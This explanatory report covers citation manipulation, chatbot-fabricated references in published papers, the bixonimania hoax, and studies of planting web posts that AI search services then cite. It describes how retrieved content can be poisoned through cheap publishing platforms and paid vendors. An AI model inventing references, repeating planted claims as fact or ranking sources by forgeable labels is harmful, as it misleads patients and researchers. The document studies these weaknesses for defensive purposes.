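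The team also tried to buy citations. Among 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, they had found five authors with very odd records. One had received exactly 45 citations from each of many papers. The team followed the papers citing this author to a website selling an "H-index & Citations Booster", and ordered 50 citations for their invented researcher. The citations arrived in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a chemistry journal. Two of the five cited none of their listed references in the main text. The same papers also contained blocks of references to other people, apparently other customers.

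One purchase proves that the service exists but doesn't show how many researchers use it. Checking another database would expose the crudest cases. In their peak year, the five suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors with ordinary records. But sellers can also place citations in more reputable journals. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, followed up a WhatsApp advert offering 100 citations for $300. An apparent client's profile had gone from 135 citations in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many of these citations came from two fake journals, one of which had an article dated 2015 that discussed ChatGPT. Others were irrelevant references in Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature journals indexed in Web of Science.

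### What has changed since

Woelert (2026) recounts in *Why Citations Are Moribund* that in 2024 Richardson gave a cat called Larry a Google Scholar profile with an h-index of 11. Google removed Larry's citations within a week but left the citations from fake papers that Richardson had shown to be bought. By May 2025 he could find no change in how the service worked. Two fake journals had entered Google Scholar through PhilPapers, a philosophy index, which deleted all their articles within days of a post by Richardson.

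The method still worked later that year. *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes an engineer who had uploaded ten short documents to a preprint server in two days. In five of them, he was an author of all 37 papers in the reference list. His h-index was 19. A Retraction Watch investigator recalculated it as 13 without self-citations, 12 without preprints, conference papers and other sources with little or no review, and 9 with both groups excluded. Excluding conference papers is harsh in computing and engineering, where some conferences review carefully. Google did not respond to questions. Preprint servers have done more. For example, arXiv now rejects computer science review papers that no journal or conference has accepted.

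A high citation count doesn't show that the researcher cheated. In Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, three computer scientists describe finding a reworded copy of their preprint under the names of six people who did not exist. The copy cited many irrelevant papers by a researcher in China. One of his conference papers had 91 citations, all but four of them from preprint servers. He denied involvement and said he had asked the servers to remove the fakes. One of the three scientists pointed out that someone could also plant citations to make a rival look dishonest. Whoever planted the citations, readers and software that ranks papers can no longer use the count to measure what other researchers thought of the work.

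### References to papers that do not exist

Unlike the methods described so far, which someone has to plan, a fabricated reference often gets into a paper by accident. An author asks a chatbot for sources or help formatting a bibliography, and some of the references it returns are invented. The claim appears supported to readers whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a fabricated reference that names three psychologists who have published together, on a subject the first of them studies. Its title recombines words from their real papers. The journal exists, the volume matches the year, and the DOI begins like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere. When researchers asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health, nearly 20% of the 176 references cited works that don't exist. Of the others,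 45% contained errors, often in the DOI.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, began counting invented references after a near miss. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that an AI tool had inserted one while polishing a commentary. Topaz missed it despite specifically checking the references, but a journal editor caught it.

In an audit published in The Lancet in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, the US government's full-text archive, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each reference, software fetched the record for the stated identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. Filters then removed false alarms, such as shortened titles, from the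 mismatches. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and the free index OpenAlex. If none of them had the title, the reference counted as fabricated. If the work existed under a different identifier, the reference counted as an ordinary error.

The audit verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. There are two ways to express the growth:

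| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

About one paper in 277 contained fabricated references. That is about 36 papers in every 10,000, with 56.9 fabricated references in total, or roughly 1.6 per affected paper. Over the whole period, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. In the worst case, 18 of a paper's 30 references were fabricated, each fitted to a narrow topic in urology and credited to real urologists.

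About 91% of the references that the system flagged were fabricated, judging by a check of 500 records. Nobody measured how many fakes it missed, according to Practical Neurology. It also skipped references without a PubMed identifier, which made up almost a quarter of the total and probably included many fakes, since an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The audit can't establish what caused the fabrications either. The rise began in mid-2024, when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have started to appear. But one pair of authors co-wrote 11 papers in a single surgical journal with 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects, which looks more like the work of a paper mill.

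Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science) and PubMed Central. Software searched for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside references to things like news articles and repaired badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team looked up the references that were still unmatched in Google Scholar.

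Some references had always failed such a test because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team took the failure rate before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

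Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. Part of the gap arises because Topaz's team skipped some references and used only the open-access subset. The higher estimate may also be too high, because anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. Still, the excess of unmatched titles was larger in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which typing errors wouldn't explain.

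A third count, by Naddaf and Quill, supports the higher range. They worked with the company Grounded AI to screen just over 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 had at least one reference that appeared not to exist, which is about one in 62 of all the publications screened. That is several times the rate in Topaz's audit for the same year, although the sample covered all subjects and included books. Topaz's figures are best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues give a better idea of scale, but their method can't identify which references are false.

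Both teams found the problem spread thinly over many papers, which fits careless use of chatbots better than organised fraud. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many cases were probably honest mistakes and that correction may suit such papers better than retraction (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want every affected paper retracted because authors are responsible for the whole text. When Topaz's team checked, 98.4% of the papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

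### From invented title to cited paper

Google Scholar builds its index partly from papers' reference lists. It can create an entry for a paper it doesn't hold from a reference alone, so a fabricated reference can get an entry too. Ibrahim and colleagues demonstrated this by listing papers they had never written or uploaded. Google Scholar indexed those papers and added their citations to an invented author's total.

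Suppose a chatbot invents a paper on magnesium and sleep, and a hurried author cites it without trying to open it. Google Scholar indexes the published reference list and creates an entry for the title, with one citation. A second author gets the same reference from a chatbot or copies it from the first paper, then searches for the title and finds the entry. The second author takes this as confirmation and cites the paper, also without trying to open it. The entry now shows two citations, so the paper looks more credible to a third author than it did to the second.

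Zhao and colleagues found a steeply growing share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. These entries weaken their own test, which accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently. Software that verifies references has the same weakness if it treats a catalogue entry alone as proof that a paper exists. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), other papers are already citing some of the fabricated references identified in Topaz's audit, and some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to set treatment guidelines.

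Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

Invented references also distort reputations. The real researchers they named had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable genuine references. Chatbots tend to attach the names of already well-known researchers to papers that don't exist, giving them credit for work nobody did.

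### Invented authors and borrowed names

Models also invent the researchers, and they often reuse the same names. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini for fictional experts, with 30 prompts of each type. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. When the prompt asked for two experts, 23% of the answers paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. Without further instructions, a model tends to produce a name with a high probability, so thousands of unconnected users get the same few names. Later versions of Claude used Vasquez less.

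Brzozowski and Chung followed these names to Zenodo, an open repository run by CERN that gives a genuine DOI to anything a registered user uploads. They searched it for two journal titles that had turned up beside the invented authors. Neither journal has a publisher's record in Crossref. The search returned 1,661 records, of which six were legitimate papers from a similarly named journal. The other 1,655 had listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the registration agency's timestamps showed that 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez, whose name was not one of the search terms, was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

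The timestamps are strong evidence of backdating because the uploader can't change them. The names are weaker evidence, because real people called Marcus Chen exist and, among the collection's most frequent authors, only Vasquez had a name that any model was known to produce unusually often. A forger can also avoid such names by asking for different ones. As of May 2026, the damage was still only potential. Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, had indexed none of the records, and Brzozowski and Chung had found no real papers citing them.

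Forgers can borrow a real researcher's reputation by naming them as an author. In November 2026, 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) retold a Times Higher Education investigation. It began when Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received a Google Scholar alert for a new paper under his name on AI and sustainable development. The topic was close to his own work, but he had never seen the paper, and he judged from its text and references that an AI model had written it. A sister journal with the same editors had published dozens of papers under famous names, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, and it told him the article was gone, but the paper was still online under another author's name. Two days later the journal changed the name again.

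## Has forged scholarship already reached the answers AI assistants give?

Invented research has reached the answers of several major AI assistants, but in the best-documented cases researchers planted it as a test. The best-known example is bixonimania, an eye condition that a team in Sweden made up in 2024. There is much less evidence that anyone forges research in earnest to change what assistants tell people.

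### The disease that didn't exist

While teaching students how developers build language models, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, decided to put a made-up word on the open web and see whether it appeared in the models' answers. Few of her students knew where the training data came from, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She thought the word would need a university and a named researcher behind it, and that it should appear in several places.

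The supposed disease turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Even the name was a clue to doctors that the disease was fake, because they use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

Bixonimania, an invented disease, first appeared in March 2024 in one of two posts on Medium, a site where anyone can open an account and publish. Two preprints followed on the server Preprints.org. The server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. *Bixonimania*, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), went online on 6 May, two days after submission. The listed authors are also invented. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test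 Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

Anyone who read either paper through would have realized it was a joke. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* reports 92% accuracy and describes this as impressive "as this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* describes a trial that recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Both papers credit the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding, and the first acknowledges a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

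The abstracts contain no such admissions. A specialist might still have become suspicious, because both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. The second also mentions skin types Q and Z, although the scale it refers to goes from I to VI. Other readers would have seen a rare condition, a statistically significant result and a call for further research. An AI assistant that retrieved only the abstract would have received the same summary, without the admissions.

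The reference lists made the disease look better established than it was. Reference 9 in the first preprint is listed as a page from a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", but it is a Medium post from the account behind the hoax. The label "Fictional Reference" appears only at the very end of the entry. Other references have "bixonimania" in their titles and are dated 2022 or 2023, before anyone had used the word. A person or program that counted sources without opening them would have found what looked like several independent research groups.

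### Which assistants repeated it, and when

Nature reported on the invented disease bixonimania in April 2026, under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". According to its report, which Smithsonian magazine summarises, AI assistants included the disease in their answers as early as April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

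When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the assistants first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they suggested pigmentation disorders and eventually bixonimania, the disease she had invented. A patient who accepted the first plausible suggestion would not have seen bixonimania mentioned.

The dates make the preprints' role doubtful. The first was online for only the last five days of April 2024, so any answer from earlier in the month that drew on planted material must have used the blog posts. The second can't have affected any of the April answers. Answers that appeared within weeks more likely came from a live web search than from training data, because developers usually need months to collect data and train a model. Osmanovic Thunström, however, explains the experiment mainly in terms of Common Crawl,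 a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use for training. She had expected the assistants to filter out the preprints, and thought even the blog posts were too few to have an effect.

### From preprint to peer-reviewed journal

Bixonimania entered the peer-reviewed literature in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing screens, the three dermatologists described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. Their reference list gives the preprint's full title, which ends with a joke about randomised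 controlled trials (RCTs), "an RCT with an r-BS design".

This was one sentence in a paper with 13 references, and the measurements on the patients don't depend on it. It closely follows the preprint's abstract, so whoever or whatever produced it may have used only the abstract. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references and don't check them, according to the newsletter aicentral. That would fit the fabricated references now spreading through medical papers, but nobody has established how this reference got into the paper.

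The citation gave bixonimania several credibility signals that the hoaxers hadn't forged. The citing article had real authors at a real hospital, and it appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that belonged to the large publisher Springer Nature. PubMed Central also carried it. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made assistants more likely to treat the disease as real. That's a reasonable guess, but she doesn't compare assistants' answers from before and after the article appeared.

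Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. aicentral attributes the retraction to an inquiry from Nature and argues that no check inside the publishing system had caught the fake. Nature's report came out on 7 April. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the first preprint.

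Ernst (2026), in *cureus is a very strange journal*, says Cureus published about 50,000 papers in 2025 and cites a Retraction Watch report that Clarivate has dropped the journal from its master list, which means it loses its place in Web of Science and its impact factor. An assistant that accepted only journals listed in Web of Science would have let the bixonimania article through in 2024. The delisting is not a judgment on that article.

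### How much the case proves

The experiment had no control condition, such as a second made-up name that appeared nowhere online, so it can't show how often assistants would have invented an answer anyway. A user who asks what bixonimania is implies that it exists, and a language model can produce a plausible definition for almost any medical-sounding word. Copilot could have given its vague answer without any source. Gemini's answer is harder to explain that way, because the link to blue light came from the planted texts. The most convincing evidence that those texts reached the assistants is the answers that named the disease from symptoms alone, since the user had not supplied the word.

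Bixonimania is good evidence that planted text can reach medical answers. But because the fake disease was described in both blog posts and preprints, it is hard to tell whether the academic form helped. Separating their effects would have required at least two more fake diseases, one described only on blogs and the other only in preprints.

Some assistants still suggested bixonimania in 2026 when given its symptoms, while several gave corrected answers after Nature's report. The corrections don't necessarily mean the models had become better at judging sources, because a search for the name now brings up news stories about the hoax. Those stories also make it impossible to repeat the test cleanly with bixonimania.

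The accounts of the case also describe individual answers, but don't report how often such answers appeared or how many users received them. aicentral cites a viral thread from May 2026, which claimed ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people, as an example of people reading only the headline.

### A controlled test on ordinary websites

The field study by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai fills several of these gaps. Before posting anything, the researchers asked ten AI-search services about each invented topic and used only the topics for which no service gave a substantive answer. They also put distinctive phrases and numbers into their articles so that they could trace an answer containing them to their own text, even when the answer didn't cite it.

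To find out which sites the services cited, researchers put 120 questions to each service in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. The share of citations that came from a service's top 20 sites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese company Baidu. Between six and ten of each service's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and most reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

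For the main experiment, the researchers wrote articles on three topics and published each on nine platforms. One topic was a fabricated concept, one a fabricated product and one a real debate about technology, to which they added their own invented details. They asked every service the same questions daily for a week. The fabricated concept did much better than the other two topics:

| Topic | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a marker |
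|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Fabricated product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only services that cited a post on the topic, from the day each first did so, so they overstate what a typical user would have seen. Across all ten services over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

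A citation often had no visible effect on the answer's wording. Perplexity cited the fabricated concept in 37.1% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated a marker. Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, repeated markers in 65.7%. Citation counts alone would understate the difference between the two services.

The weak result for the real debate is mildly reassuring, because most important questions already have a literature. Other material on the debate may have diluted the effect of the planted posts. But the three topics also differed in subject and in the kind of question asked, so Liu and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the other material alone. The first success was repeated in a second round with ten more fabricated topics, on subjects such as food and entertainment. At least one service cited or repeated the planted material for nine of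 them.

Deleting the articles didn't immediately remove them from answers. The team deleted them all after 11 days and kept asking the assistants questions for four more days. Doubao was still citing the fabricated concept on the last day. The services may have stored copies or been slow to update their indexes, and either would also delay the effect of withdrawing a fake preprint.

The study tested whether planted text could get into answers, but not whether making it look like research helped. The articles went on sites such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu, not in journals or on preprint servers. Every article contained at least three "authority cues", such as statistics, attributed quotations or links, and the team didn't test versions without them. The team avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons, and services might filter their sources more strictly on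 those topics. The 120 questions covered products, technical documentation, news and opinions, so the citation counts don't show how much assistants rely on journals for medical questions. Bixonimania remains the better evidence on that point, despite its weaker design.

### Paying for a place in the answer

Firms that sell visibility in AI answers call their service generative engine optimisation. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-speaking one. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month, and those that disclosed client numbers claimed between five and more than 800. Most offered to monitor what assistants said about a client and to write or rewrite material. Fewer also offered to spread the material across several sites.

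These are sales claims, and much of the business may be ordinary marketing. A company that pays for articles about a product it really makes hasn't forged anything, although readers of the assistant's answer may not realise that the source is an advertisement.

The researchers' $14 purchase came closer to forged scholarship. They invented an imaging technique, PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography, and gave it technical details such as a resolution of 0.37 micrometres. Posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication, they bought the vendor's cheapest option. The vendor had posts up on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of payment. One assistant, Doubao, cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details in its answer.

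The accounts that published the posts had covered unrelated commercial subjects before, which suggests that the vendor used established accounts rather than opening new ones for the order. The speed also left little time for anyone to check whether PedoSAT existed. But a single order for a name with no competition online can't show how well the service would work on an established medical topic.

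### Is anyone doing this in earnest?

There is little evidence that anyone has set up a fake institute or journal in earnest to supply AI assistants with false findings. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that malicious actors inside or outside academia might be using her method, but she named none. The $14 vendor shows that the service is for sale, but its client in that case was a research team.

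The backdated records that Brzozowski and Chung found on Zenodo are suspicious, but they aren't clear evidence of an attempt to influence AI systems. Whoever uploaded them may have been padding a publication list or preparing journals for sale to authors.

The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because a successful operation would be hard to recognise. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer normally shows a web address but not who paid for the page, who owns the account or why they posted. Investigators would usually need evidence from outside the page, such as a payment record or a vendor's admission.

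A forger who only wanted to get a new name into AI answers would have little reason to pay a paper mill. First authorship on a mill's paper often costs hundreds of dollars, and the paper may take months to appear. Preprints.org charges nothing and posted the second bixonimania paper in two days. The $14 order produced a citation in an AI answer the same evening. A journal article would be worth the extra money if assistants trusted it more, or if the forger also needed to convince doctors or regulators.

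Contamination can also be accidental. Banchhor and colleagues had no reason to promote a fake disease, but their article gave it more credibility than the hoaxers could have alone. Paper mills add false findings to the literature on a much larger scale.

This kind of contamination could easily be the most common, but it is also the hardest to trace. Researchers can test assistants with retracted papers because there is a public list of them, but not with mill papers that nobody has caught. When an answer mentioned the disease she had invented, Osmanovic Thunström could recognise it because nobody else had used its name. But a mill paper's claim that a certain microRNA slows the growth of stomach cancer may look much like the claims in hundreds of other papers, some of them genuine. An assistant that repeats it may have learned it from any of them.

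## Do models believe a claim more when it looks academic?

Models often accept a claim more readily when it looks academic, but not always. A research agent that reads a false document is more likely to adopt its conclusion if the document resembles a paper from a major institute than if it resembles a forum post. But some models seem to become more doubtful when a prompt attaches a citation to a single sentence. The bixonimania experiment did not show whether the academic form made any difference. Several studies from 2026 test this more directly by keeping a claim fixed and changing its apparent source.

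"Believe" is shorthand here for what researchers can observe, which is whether a model endorses a claim, picks it over a rival claim or repeats it in a report. A model may do one of these without the others, and most of the studies measure only one.

### A citation attached to one sentence

To test single claims, Khurana and colleagues built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts. They took claims, half true and half false, from existing question sets in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They attached either a real or a fabricated citation to each claim, giving a 2×2 design with about 55,000 prompts per combination. Every claim also appeared without a citation, as a baseline.

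The true claims make the design useful. An earlier benchmark, FalseCite, paired only false claims with fabricated citations and found that the citations increased errors. But a test with only false claims can't distinguish a model that has become better at spotting falsehoods from one that has started to doubt everything.

The researchers tested seven models, most of them small or inexpensive, and list larger frontier models as future work. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven, by 3 to 22 percentage points:

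| Model | Rise in errors on true claims (points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 19.6 | fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | more |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 | more |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 | more |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 | little change |

Khurana and colleagues interpret the rise as a failure of reasoning under "authority pressure". That interpretation fits the true claims poorly, because the citation supports them and a model that deferred to it would be right. The table suggests that the top three models may instead have become more reluctant to endorse any claim with a citation attached. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate, for example, rose 15 points on true claims but fell 6.5 points on false ones. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which neither deference nor doubt explains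 well.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so the models weren't detecting the fabrication.

Models had good reason to doubt many of the citations. By design, half came from a different field than the claim, so a statement about the law might cite a medical journal. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7% when the citation was also legal and 36% when it came from another field. For general knowledge claims, even the "real" citations were mismatched, because the researchers took them from papers in the other three fields. Fabricated citations also caused the most errors in general knowledge, with error rates on true claims as high as 78%.

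The wording mattered too. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was the worst or second-worst format for five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year did the least harm for six.

### What counts as a hallucination

The reliability of these error rates depends on a second model, Qwen3-8B, which judged whether each answer was a hallucination. It received the claim's true label and some details of the citation, but it couldn't check whether the cited source existed.

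Suppose a prompt cites a paper in a liver journal for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It is easy to label "No, it's Sydney" as wrong and "Yes, though a liver journal is an odd source for that" as right. But a model might also answer that it can't find the paper and therefore can't confirm the claim. The judge had to give such an answer a single label, even though it is right about the citation and too cautious about Canberra.

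The paper doesn't print the judge's instructions, so we don't know how the judge marked cautious answers that questioned a fake reference. If it marked them as hallucinations, part of the rise on true claims reflects justified doubt. The same cautious answer to a false claim would probably count as correct. Strict marking could therefore produce the split in the table even if the models never denied a fact outright. Two human annotators labelled 1,500 of the answers and agreed with each other 90.7% of the time. This suggests that most answers were easy to classify, but it doesn't show how anyone classified the cautious ones.

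Khurana and colleagues also slightly overstate their headline result. They say every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation, but in their own figures, Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 24% in that condition and 42% on false claims with no citation.

AuthorityBench gives clearer evidence on journal prestige. It drew the venues for its fabricated citations from a pool of 480, sorted into four tiers using published journal rankings where these existed. Each model's error rate differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between its best and worst tiers, and no model's rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. A made-up citation to Nature had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal. The judge's handling of doubtful answers matters less here because it would have applied equally to every tier.

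### When two sources disagree

A retrieval system often fetches documents that contradict each other, and the model has to choose which to believe. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the named source affects that choice in 13 open-weight models. They used fictional people, buildings and events so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

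A typical prompt contained two tables that gave different nationalities for a fictional woman, one according to a fictional civil registry and the other according to a social media user. The researchers asked which nationality was correct and measured how much the sources' names changed the probability of each answer. They ran every pair in both orders because an option's position tends to affect a model's answer.

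All 13 models in the study put more weight on a claim with a named source than on one without. When both claims had sources, the models collectively ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Adding an academic title to a person's name had only a weak effect. The sources did not include journals, so the study shows that models favor institutions, but not that they favor scholarship.

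Repetition could reverse the ranking. When two social media users gave the same answer, true or false, in separate tables, all the models switched from the government agency's answer to theirs. They did much the same when the second table was an exact copy from the same user. But most of the effect disappeared when the researchers named both users above a single table, so the models were responding to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it.

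This weakness helps forgers because copying a claim is far easier than getting a government agency to publish it. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The tests used short tables and multiple-choice questions, so the training may not work as well on real documents.

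### Journal names and familiar websites

The journal's name also strongly affects which papers assistants choose to show users. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles with the same meaning but different source labels. For research papers, the labels were the names of leading journals and conferences in five fields. A model that chose only on content would have picked each label about equally often.

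The models chose papers labelled with the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was medicine but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. This is sensible if the label is genuine, because a medical journal's editors know how to assess a drug trial. But the two papers in this test were equivalent, so the label was no guide to their quality, and a forged label would have worked just as well as a real one. Some prestige also carried over between fields, with the journals PNAS and Nature Human Behaviour ranking highly on nearly every subject.

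Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. For journals they used the h5-index, which is the h-index calculated over articles from the past five years, and models consistently favoured journals with higher values. Models were much less consistent about news outlets. Some preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer, and giving the year an outlet was established could have a different effect from giving its age. The h5-index, the only credential that worked reliably, is based on citations, which people can buy.

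The models generally treated a source's web address much like its name when the two looked alike. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this. They didn't test hijacked journals, but a cloned journal site with a similar address is the obvious example. They also cite earlier work in which models' bias toward authoritative sources made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

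Identical papers are rare in real searches, so Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 agents run their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They defined a source as a website, such as ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform for journals. A separate model, which couldn't see the websites' names, judged how many of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

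Every agent favoured some websites and avoided others, and the agents largely agreed on which. To test whether the website's name caused this, the researchers swapped the website labels on pairs of results and left the titles and text alone. In the searches for papers, all 12 agents chose an item more often under a favoured label than under an avoided one, by 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points.

Agents could also choose a result from a favoured website over one that better matched the user's request. Across the three kinds of search, Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, such as being on the right subject or using the right method. When the weaker match came from a favoured site and the stronger one from an avoided site, the typical agent picked the weaker match 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. The study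 didn't measure whether the science was sound.

Models could acquire such preferences from ordinary training. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding the choice that better met the request. They labelled the products with invented shop names and arranged for one shop to have the better product in 80% of the pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, no preference developed. The experiment used shops, but a model could learn in the same way to favour a publisher whose papers have been better on average. A forger who used that publisher's name would then benefit from its record.

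Instructions did little to remove these preferences. Khan and colleagues told models choosing between news stories not to favour any outlet, but this had little effect and sometimes strengthened the bias. In shopping searches, Song and colleagues told agents that a website had no bearing on a product's price, and their choices barely changed. Supplying the missing price helped in all five models tested. This suggests that agents rely on the source's name partly to make up for missing information about the item, and an agent that has only a paper's abstract lacks much of the information about that paper.

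Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't a reliable way to find its preferences. Khan and colleagues found that the sources models named as better often differed from those they favoured in practice. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, 38 of 195 comparisons showed a significant preference in one direction when the model settled a conflict and in the opposite direction when it rated the sources.

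### False advice in hospital notes

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health that tested how AI models respond to false medical advice. Researchers at the New York hospital group took real discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, and added one false recommendation to each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

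Models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of the hospital notes but only 8.9% of the social media posts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Across all the neutrally worded material, they accepted it 31.7% of the time. GPT models did best, while a small Gemma model accepted 63.6% of the false claims.

Reports differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai mentions nine models and over a million prompts, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20 models. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also gives 20 models, with over three million queries.

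The format of the text can't explain all of the 37-point gap, because the notes and the posts contained different false claims. Models' training data will usually include many public corrections of a popular Reddit myth, but nobody has corrected a sentence that a researcher has just added to a discharge summary. The false sentence in a note also appears among many true ones. A fairer comparison would have put the same advice into both formats.

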